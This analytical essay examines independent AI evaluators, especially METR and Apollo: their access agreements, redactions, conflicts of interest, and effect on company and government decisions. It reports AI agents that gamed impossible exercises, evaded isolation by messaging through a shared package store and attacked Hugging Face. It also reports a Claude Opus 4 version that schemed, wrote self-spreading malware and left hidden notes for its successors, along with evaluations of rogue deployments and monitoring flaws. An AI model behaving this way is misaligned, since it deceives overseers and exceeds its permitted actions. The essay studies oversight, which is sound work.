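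The argument for an immediate treaty has a similar structure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Four claims must all be true for superintelligence built with current techniques to cause a catastrophe. The decision to adopt their treaty depends on two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries must enact it now. The book argues for these two far less fully.

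The conditional pause is weakest at the test and the immediate pause at the political agreement, so counting steps doesn't show which plan is better. Someone who trusts governments more than tests should prefer an immediate pause, and someone who trusts tests more should prefer to wait for a test result.

The same arithmetic gives a reason to work on both plans. If each independently had a 24% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 42%. The real gain would be smaller, because both plans need governments willing to restrain a powerful industry. It could disappear if work on one plan made the other less likely to succeed.

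### How far each side uses the other's work

Public alarm probably helped to create some of the evaluators' jobs. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) traces a sequence that starts with the pause letter of March 2023 and a statement on extinction risk that many leading AI experts signed two months later. That autumn, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, and the Bletchley Park summit led to new testing institutes. By May 2024, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of them. Governments built the institutes only once experts were publicly alarmed, but this doesn't prove that the letter caused any of it, since politicians had also just seen from ChatGPT what AI could do.

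Campaigners differ in how much they use evaluators' findings. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, Alfour says ControlAI relies far more on the 2023 extinction statement than on any test result, because a plain warning from leading experts is more useful than technical findings without context. The tests it does cite, Palisade's on shutdown and Anthropic's on blackmail, involve behaviour that a lawmaker can understand from one sentence. A time horizon is harder to explain that briefly.

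Other campaigners do use evaluators' results. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* bases its case for compulsory outside evaluation on a May 2026 METR report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. PauseAI's website has both a page explaining how evaluations can help to govern AI and a guide to handing out flyers. The Future of Life Institute combines the two kinds of work. Its 2026 piece *The most urgent warning shot yet* presents the institute's latest safety grades for AI companies alongside news of company employees who want the option of a slowdown.

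Findings can take on a different meaning when campaigners use them. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* introduced a public website that uses published test results to show how close AI might be to a takeover. The site marked METR's measure as 100% when a model could complete half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. A commenter who appeared to work at METR replied that eight hours was not enough autonomy for a takeover, and that METR's working lower bound was 40. The 27 hours METR reported in November 2026 is more than three times the website's threshold but below the one the commenter gave.

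Evaluators make some use of public concern. In September 2026 the heads of METR and Apollo testified at a US Senate hearing on rogue AI. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) opens with the "recent rise in interest (and concern)" about AI. Painter, METR's president, presents this as a reason why policymakers need reliable facts, not as evidence of danger. He asked for more public information about models' capabilities, safeguards and incidents, and several senators supported him, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

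Apollo's chief executive also argued mainly from measurements. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, notes that Claude could make the training code for a small model run three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. But Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the senators also disagreed about whether slowing down would hand the lead to China. No test of a model can settle that, so other people must make much of the political argument.

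### Where the roles conflict

Evaluators who campaigned for a ban could lose access to unreleased models, as some have told Alfour. They could also lose credibility with people who don't already fear AI. David Sacks, while serving as President Trump's adviser on AI, said that tests for scheming rested on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. That accusation would be easier to believe if the testers also protested outside OpenAI's offices.

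Evaluators can lose trust by seeming too friendly to AI companies as well as by seeming too hostile. Leicht warns in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations lose support as a policy tool when their results look like part of a company's publicity.

A campaign group that asks companies to stop when a test shows danger accepts that they may continue until then, and every reassuring result becomes an argument against the campaign. The group may also have to explain thresholds and error margins to people who stop at a petition table for half a minute. But a group that ignores test results will struggle to explain why this year's models are more worrying than last year's.

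Dividing the work between organisations avoids some of these conflicts, because nobody has to do both jobs at once. People can also change roles. Daniel Kokotajlo told the same hearing that he left OpenAI partly so that he could speak more freely (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). He now leads the AI Futures Project, where he warns the public about superintelligence.

Two organisations can still hinder each other. Holly Elmore has described an outside game, in which campaigners make a radical demand, and an inside game, in which experts use the pressure to win something more precise. The contributor who proposed the self-copying threshold doubted that this would work for AI. He thought the best safety research happened inside the companies and was hard to explain, so public pressure would lead them to do work that merely looked good. If the public turned against one training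 method, for example, a company might switch to a more dangerous one that nobody had heard of. He compared this with environmental campaigns that replaced plastic bags with paper ones. His objection is strongest against campaigns about research methods and much weaker against a demand to stop training larger models, which a company can't easily pretend to meet.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, was more worried about how campaigning would affect safety researchers. In 2023 he described two futures for their community. In the first, it resembled early hacker culture. The people who knew most about the latest models gathered there to experiment and exchange ideas, and talented newcomers wanted to join them. When the public eventually demanded regulation, these people were ready to staff the institutions. In the second, the community resembled the environmental movement. It reached more people but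 drove away many of the most capable researchers. Its members exaggerated the dangers of current models and opposed useful safety research in case it helped the companies, and the resulting laws had many loopholes.

Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures. He thought campaigns for strong regulation could be valuable and asked campaigners to look for ways to limit the damage to the culture. A critic answered that either future could just as easily go the other way, with the hackers making progress too slowly or drawing more talent into building AI, and the movement winning major laws, as environmentalists have. Ngo replied that he cared about how people would think as well as what they would achieve, because good research depends on curiosity.

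He had reason to worry about researchers who feel obliged to be gloomy. But even in his hopeful picture, the public at some point demands regulation, and he doesn't explain who would persuade them to. If his hackers spend all their time with the models, campaigners will probably have to do the persuading.

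## Can evaluators publish what companies do not want known?

Lawmakers and campaigners can act on an evaluator's finding only if they hear about it. Evaluators can publish what they like about a model that anyone can use. To test an unreleased model or see a company's internal records, they have to sign an agreement, and its terms determine who can stop publication. Those terms have improved a great deal since 2023, but unevenly. METR published a report that no company could veto, but a month later, in June 2026, it accepted OpenAI's right to approve another.

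### Pilots under nondisclosure agreements

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. It worked under nondisclosure agreements, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing anything. Neither company had formally committed to considering the results before releasing its models.

Access was poor as well. OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could handle longer texts. It also didn't let them fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to bring out abilities that ordinary instructions might miss. OpenAI conceded in its system card that nobody could reliably judge the released model's riskiest abilities without fine-tuning and access to the final version.

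METR later stated that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. It was worried about safetywashing, because some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. METR disputed that belief even though it flattered both the companies and METR itself.

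*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, complained that many people in AI safety still thought METR routinely saw models before release, although it seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. METR was short of staff at the time, but it thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle.

Under a different arrangement in October 2025, Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, and asked METR to review the argument. METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It could also comment publicly on the passages Anthropic removed before publication, including whether it thought removing them was appropriate. Anthropic still chose the subject, but it could no longer remove evidence without METR being able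 to tell readers.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR got further in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published that May, examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR had access to the companies' best internal models, including their raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each company also shared non-public information about how its staff used and monitored agents.

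METR first wrote a private report for each of four companies. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the final text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become harder to shut down within months. No company would have chosen to advertise this about its own systems, so the pilot is good evidence that evaluators can publish some unwelcome conclusions.

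However, each company could keep its own results from the public by leaving. Until it approved the release of its information, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had done so. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't know whether a fifth started and left. If companies with alarming results are more likely to leave, the published assessments will make the industry look safer than it is.

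The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. It did not tell readers about the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims.

METR also held back some material voluntarily. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Careful authors drop claims they can't defend, so this admission alone is not very damaging. It is more worrying that METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which a regulator or a customer would probably want more than anything else in the report. METR also challenged redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason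 to. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that this had influenced such decisions. One reader commented that the company has less need of the evaluation than the evaluator has of a good relationship with the company.

METR volunteered all this and stands by its conclusions. Critics can now quote METR's own account of the pressure it was under, instead of relying on the anonymous complaints that Alfour collected.

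The better terms applied only to that project. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. OpenAI could have blocked METR's findings on its new flagship model, a power it did not have over the industry report a month earlier. METR (2026) disclosed the approval requirement at the top of its summary.

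Individual evaluators can't easily get round these agreements. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff should not comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. They may make specific points that public evidence supports, but should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. Staff refer to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" and practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They also learn that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information.

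A company would be unwise to share its models with people who might disclose what they learn, so evaluators need some confidentiality policy to get access. But this means a METR employee who saw something frightening in an unreleased model could not simply tell a journalist. METR's silence about a model is therefore no sign that the model is safe.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the attack on Hugging Face, gives the clearest account of what an outside investigator can and can't do. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had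 meant to isolate the agents from each other, but the agents found they could exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what instructions the agents had received, how their reasoning changed and whether they tried to conceal what they did. One of the questions, which OpenAI had added, was whether the exercise itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into its systems, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

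The last of these omissions soon looked important. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the attack was just one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may dispute that count in court, but METR could not have confirmed or corrected it because the agreement did not cover the question.

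The investigators' first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI had planned no others. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they had already seen. They then had about 1,300, which they estimated covered a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the period. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but it was free to refuse them, and the public would then have received conclusions based on less than a quarter of those transcripts.

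Even with the larger set, the investigators had to take some things on trust. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI told them it had redacted nothing from the transcripts, and they saw no sign that it had, although most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of the agents' activity. They could not question the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Other copies of that model had taken part in the message board under investigation. The investigators warned that the agents they used made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

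OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to print only 30 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and they paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. According to the report's first page, no other important information is missing. Readers can't judge the changes of emphasis and tone, because they can't see the earlier drafts.

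In a footnote, the investigators said they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This influenced how they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though they stood by their main claims. The worry is sensible for anyone who wants more investigations, but it also means that a company can get gentler treatment simply because everyone knows it could have refused to let them in.

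OpenAI also published its own account. *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that METR and Redwood's assessment informed the company's analysis. METR had not seen the report before publication or checked its claims, but a hurried reader could easily suppose that it had. Although OpenAI's statement was accurate, such a misreading would give the company the legitimacy that critics fear evaluators provide.

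The agreement didn't stop the investigators from expressing alarm. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. She was giving her personal view, so she could be blunter than the joint report.

Other readers thought the terms were unacceptable. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one blamed OpenAI for imposing severe restrictions and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, when it can demand evidence without the airline's invitation. If the companies refused, the reader wanted a law to compel them.

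METR and Redwood accepted even tighter terms for another OpenAI project that summer, when each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its internal agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that the public received only a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. Secrecy is easier to defend here because a detailed description of the weaknesses could help someone exploit them. But readers who don't know about a redaction can't ask whether the company made it for security or to avoid embarrassment.

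### The dispute over editorial control

After the attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that companies host embedded evaluators who could publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies then signed an accord in which the companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. Trump called it "morally binding", but it did not specify what evaluators could see or publish. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators had to negotiate with the companies without uniform rules.

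Evaluators tried to write some. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from an industry group, they set five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports and have no other significant business with the company.
- Companies admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only for narrow reasons and for a limited time.
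- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a quarrel.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

More than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to found modern AI. The first condition could be awkward for Apollo's new product arm. The third would also let evaluators report directly to a company's board, so executives could not hide a finding from the people meant to supervise them.

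However, Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

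Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that it normally redacts confidential information. The two sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted a veto over reports by at least some evaluators.

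The companies reasonably fear leaks, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a new training method made a model more deceptive, for example, an evaluator might have to describe the method to show why. The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would also have a drawback, because evaluators who see several companies can notice when one is doing much worse than the others.

### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

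On 15 October Anthropic announced terms far closer to what evaluators had asked for. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters, the company is creating three levels of access.

| Level | What evaluators see | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic, which must approve the report |
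| Second | More information | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact parts |
| Third (METR) | Nearly what an employee sees | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact parts |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Starting a newcomer on tighter terms may be sensible, but the prospect of better terms gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, which can also veto the review.

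METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged information (such as advice from Anthropic's lawyers) or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic can also redact these kinds of information, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The company encourages its staff to share information with METR as freely as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

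If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can publicly question it without revealing the redacted text. Readers then learn that something is missing, roughly what it concerns and that an informed outsider wanted them to see it, which could damage the company's reputation. But the evidence stays hidden. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, readers knew that the company had withheld much of the best evidence but could not weigh it themselves.

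Anthropic compared the arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. METR's daily work may be similar, since its evaluators also sit among the staff and read internal documents, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order the company to do anything. American bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank's records, and the bank can't ask them to leave. Their agencies can also fine the bank, order it to change its practices or remove its executives.

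Publication is much more important to METR than to a bank examiner. Examiners' reports are mostly confidential, but the system can still work because the regulator has the power to act on them. If METR finds a danger and Anthropic ignores its private advice, METR's main remaining option is to tell the public.

The two systems also differ in scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have rotating teams of resident examiners. Six evaluators who try to read everything an employee could read may have little time left for their own tests. Krell still prefers the arrangement to none, and advises treating its findings as those of a pilot.

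Evaluators are beginning to gain some legal rights to access. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that the European Union's code of practice requires the companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Companies and evaluators may disagree about what is "adequate", but an evaluator could at least point to a written obligation, which METR could not do in 2023.

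### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If, for example, an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find independent evidence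 or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that interviews with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

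The November agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but was glad that OpenAI had admitted credible evaluators without being forced to. ITPro is more sceptical about OpenAI's motives and points to political pressure after the Hugging Face attack.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other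 employees now have a reason to be careful around evaluators, and the right to publish is of little use to an evaluator if nobody tells it anything.

### Payment, free credits and job offers

METR takes no payment for its assessments, which avoids a conflict of interest that *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) illustrates with an example from accounting. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Research on financial auditing suggests that such incentives regularly push auditors towards conclusions that suit management.

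METR doesn't seem to need the companies' money. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* listed about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free during the six days of the Hugging Face investigation. It could have paid for this itself, since the amount is well under 1% of the new commitments. But donations could not have bought the transcripts or the interviews with OpenAI's researchers.

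METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. METR has also adopted AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Evaluators largely wrote these rules for themselves, and the Forum's chair works at Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. Its employment check covers only people who work for an evaluator and an AI company at the same time, so it would miss someone who left the company last month or was waiting for a job offer there. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

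Bak-Coleman found an example of a conflict of interest in METR's disclosures for its November assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic. The question about simultaneous employment was correctly answered "No", and METR followed its own policy by disclosing the talks. Disclosure warned readers about the conflict, but the evaluator still had a personal reason not to offend Anthropic. California's 12-month rule for auditors would not have helped.

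The standard also allows a rival to own part of an evaluator, provided the evaluator discloses it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it did, Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, which would be no less misleading.

Evaluators need access to a company's next model, and as long as access is voluntary, the company can deny it without giving a reason. An evaluator can deal with other conflicts of interest by refusing a fee or taking someone off a project, but no conflict-of-interest form can deal with its hope of being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who signed the evaluators' letter, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "they know that it comes at a cost".

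### The finding that would test independence

The companies have not obviously punished METR for unwelcome findings. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR after METR published the report on the Hugging Face attack and the summary of flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. This counts against the claim that an evaluator has to stay quiet or lose access.

This episode is weaker evidence than it looks, however. OpenAI had already discussed the attack at Black Hat, a security conference, before METR's report appeared, so METR was adding detail to a scandal that was already public. The companies also badly needed evaluators by the autumn, when politicians were demanding outside scrutiny, and dropping the best-known one then would have looked terrible. They might behave differently once public attention has moved on.

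The test would be whether an evaluator could publish a serious danger that a company had not disclosed, over the company's objections and shortly before an important release or a sale of shares. To pass, the evaluator would have to include enough evidence for outsiders to judge the claim and still get access to the company's next model. METR's November assessment came closest, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had invited METR to check its claims, and Anthropic kept the strongest evidence out of the report.

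No evaluator has yet publicly passed such a test. The companies may have had nothing that serious to hide, or the evaluators may never have seen it. An evaluator may also have seen it and been unable to say so, and the silent exits and unmarked redactions of 2026 would have left readers no sign of it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI should provide better evidence, because Apollo can tell readers whenever OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said. The agreement's four months will end in about March 2027.

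## Have evaluations changed what companies and governments do?

Gabriel Alfour said he knew of no model that a company had held back because of an outside evaluation, and there is still no public example of a company cancelling or delaying a finished model on an outsider's advice. But companies have fixed safeguards and revised documents after outsiders found problems with them. In one case, an outsider advised against releasing an unfinished model, and customers never received it.

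### Outside findings and companies' own tests

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had examined. The model tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against releasing that version, even internally, according to the Bengali news site Bongshomoy, which retold an Axios report. Anthropic released a later version to customers, which it described as safe after further changes and precautions.

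This is weak evidence against Alfour. Companies produce many versions of a model before a release and discard most of them, so Anthropic would probably have replaced this one anyway. No public evidence shows that Apollo's advice delayed the launch.

Safety tests under Anthropic's own policy had a clearer effect on the same model. They suggested that Claude Opus 4 might help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic responded with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define the next danger level, including the warning signs to test for, before its models reached the current one. Anthropic released the model without specifying those signs in detail, dropping a condition that might have delayed the release. A spokesperson called the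 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic said its current policy did set capability thresholds for the next level.

The best example of a test stopping a release also comes from a company's own testing. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

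A company will sometimes give up a release because of a test, but in this case OpenAI's staff judged the model by OpenAI's own standard. Outsiders may have contributed indirectly, since groups such as Apollo helped develop tests for scheming. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

Outside findings have had more visible effects on safeguards. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR has not verified this. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also recommended changes to OpenAI's safety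 experiments on gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, and later published details of OpenAI's follow-up. Better experiments matter more for a downloadable model because the company can't recall it.

People who want AI development to be safer can count these repairs as successes, but those who want it to stop may think the repairs help it continue.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

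A reviewer's influence is easier to trace on a document than on a model, because readers can compare versions of the document. Since 2025 METR has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In March 2026 it published reviews of two versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). Anthropic had published one version in February and sent METR the other on 3 March, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. Anthropic probably revised the report at least partly in response to METR's comments.

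In May, METR gave a harsher review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

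METR had a more basic objection to the argument. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it. A company that watched only for full automation might notice the danger too late.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. The review therefore gave Anthropic a reason to improve its argument but not to restrict the model.

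Anthropic told METR what changes it planned, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. METR at first said it expected the public report to change accordingly, but later removed this statement from its page and advised readers to rely on the original review (METR, 2026). Outsiders could not have checked most of the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the survey.

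Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August, gave much more attention to partial automation. It included a revised threshold for automated AI research and new rules on redaction and review. It also addressed how much AI was already speeding up the company's work, which METR had said in May was missing. Anthropic may have added this because of METR, or because the speed-up had become too large to leave out.

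Anthropic's public answer was that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which the threshold applied. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

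In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have known how close the decision was without a reviewer who had read both versions.

Reviewers vary in how much they can check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Someone who reads only the company's report can test its reasoning much better than its facts. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

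### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR had far more information when it measured the speed-up itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and received figures on staff numbers, training, computing power and the company's use of its own AI. They neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

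METR wanted to know whether the company was improving its models faster than before, whether AI was the reason, and whether anything was likely to slow that improvement. The result surprised METR's staff, who had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz. They are therefore unlikely to have been looking for an alarming answer.

The public part of the analysis uses a single score for each model, which combines its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Anthropic calculates this score with its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR calculated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

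The interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include, and other reasonable choices give different results.

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Toby Ord's reading of the scores | about 1.4 times |
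| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

Ord, a philosopher, argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If so, part of the steeper line reflects that jump and not a lasting change of pace. But Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Rodriguez adds that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result using public data but ended up convinced by it.

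The lower figure for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, or that its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. In the first case, the doubling would partly reflect Anthropic catching up.

METR based its overall judgement of "about twice" on more than these scores. The researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out that the scores were just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had not redacted. However, the team was not unanimous, and all the published scores come from tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers.

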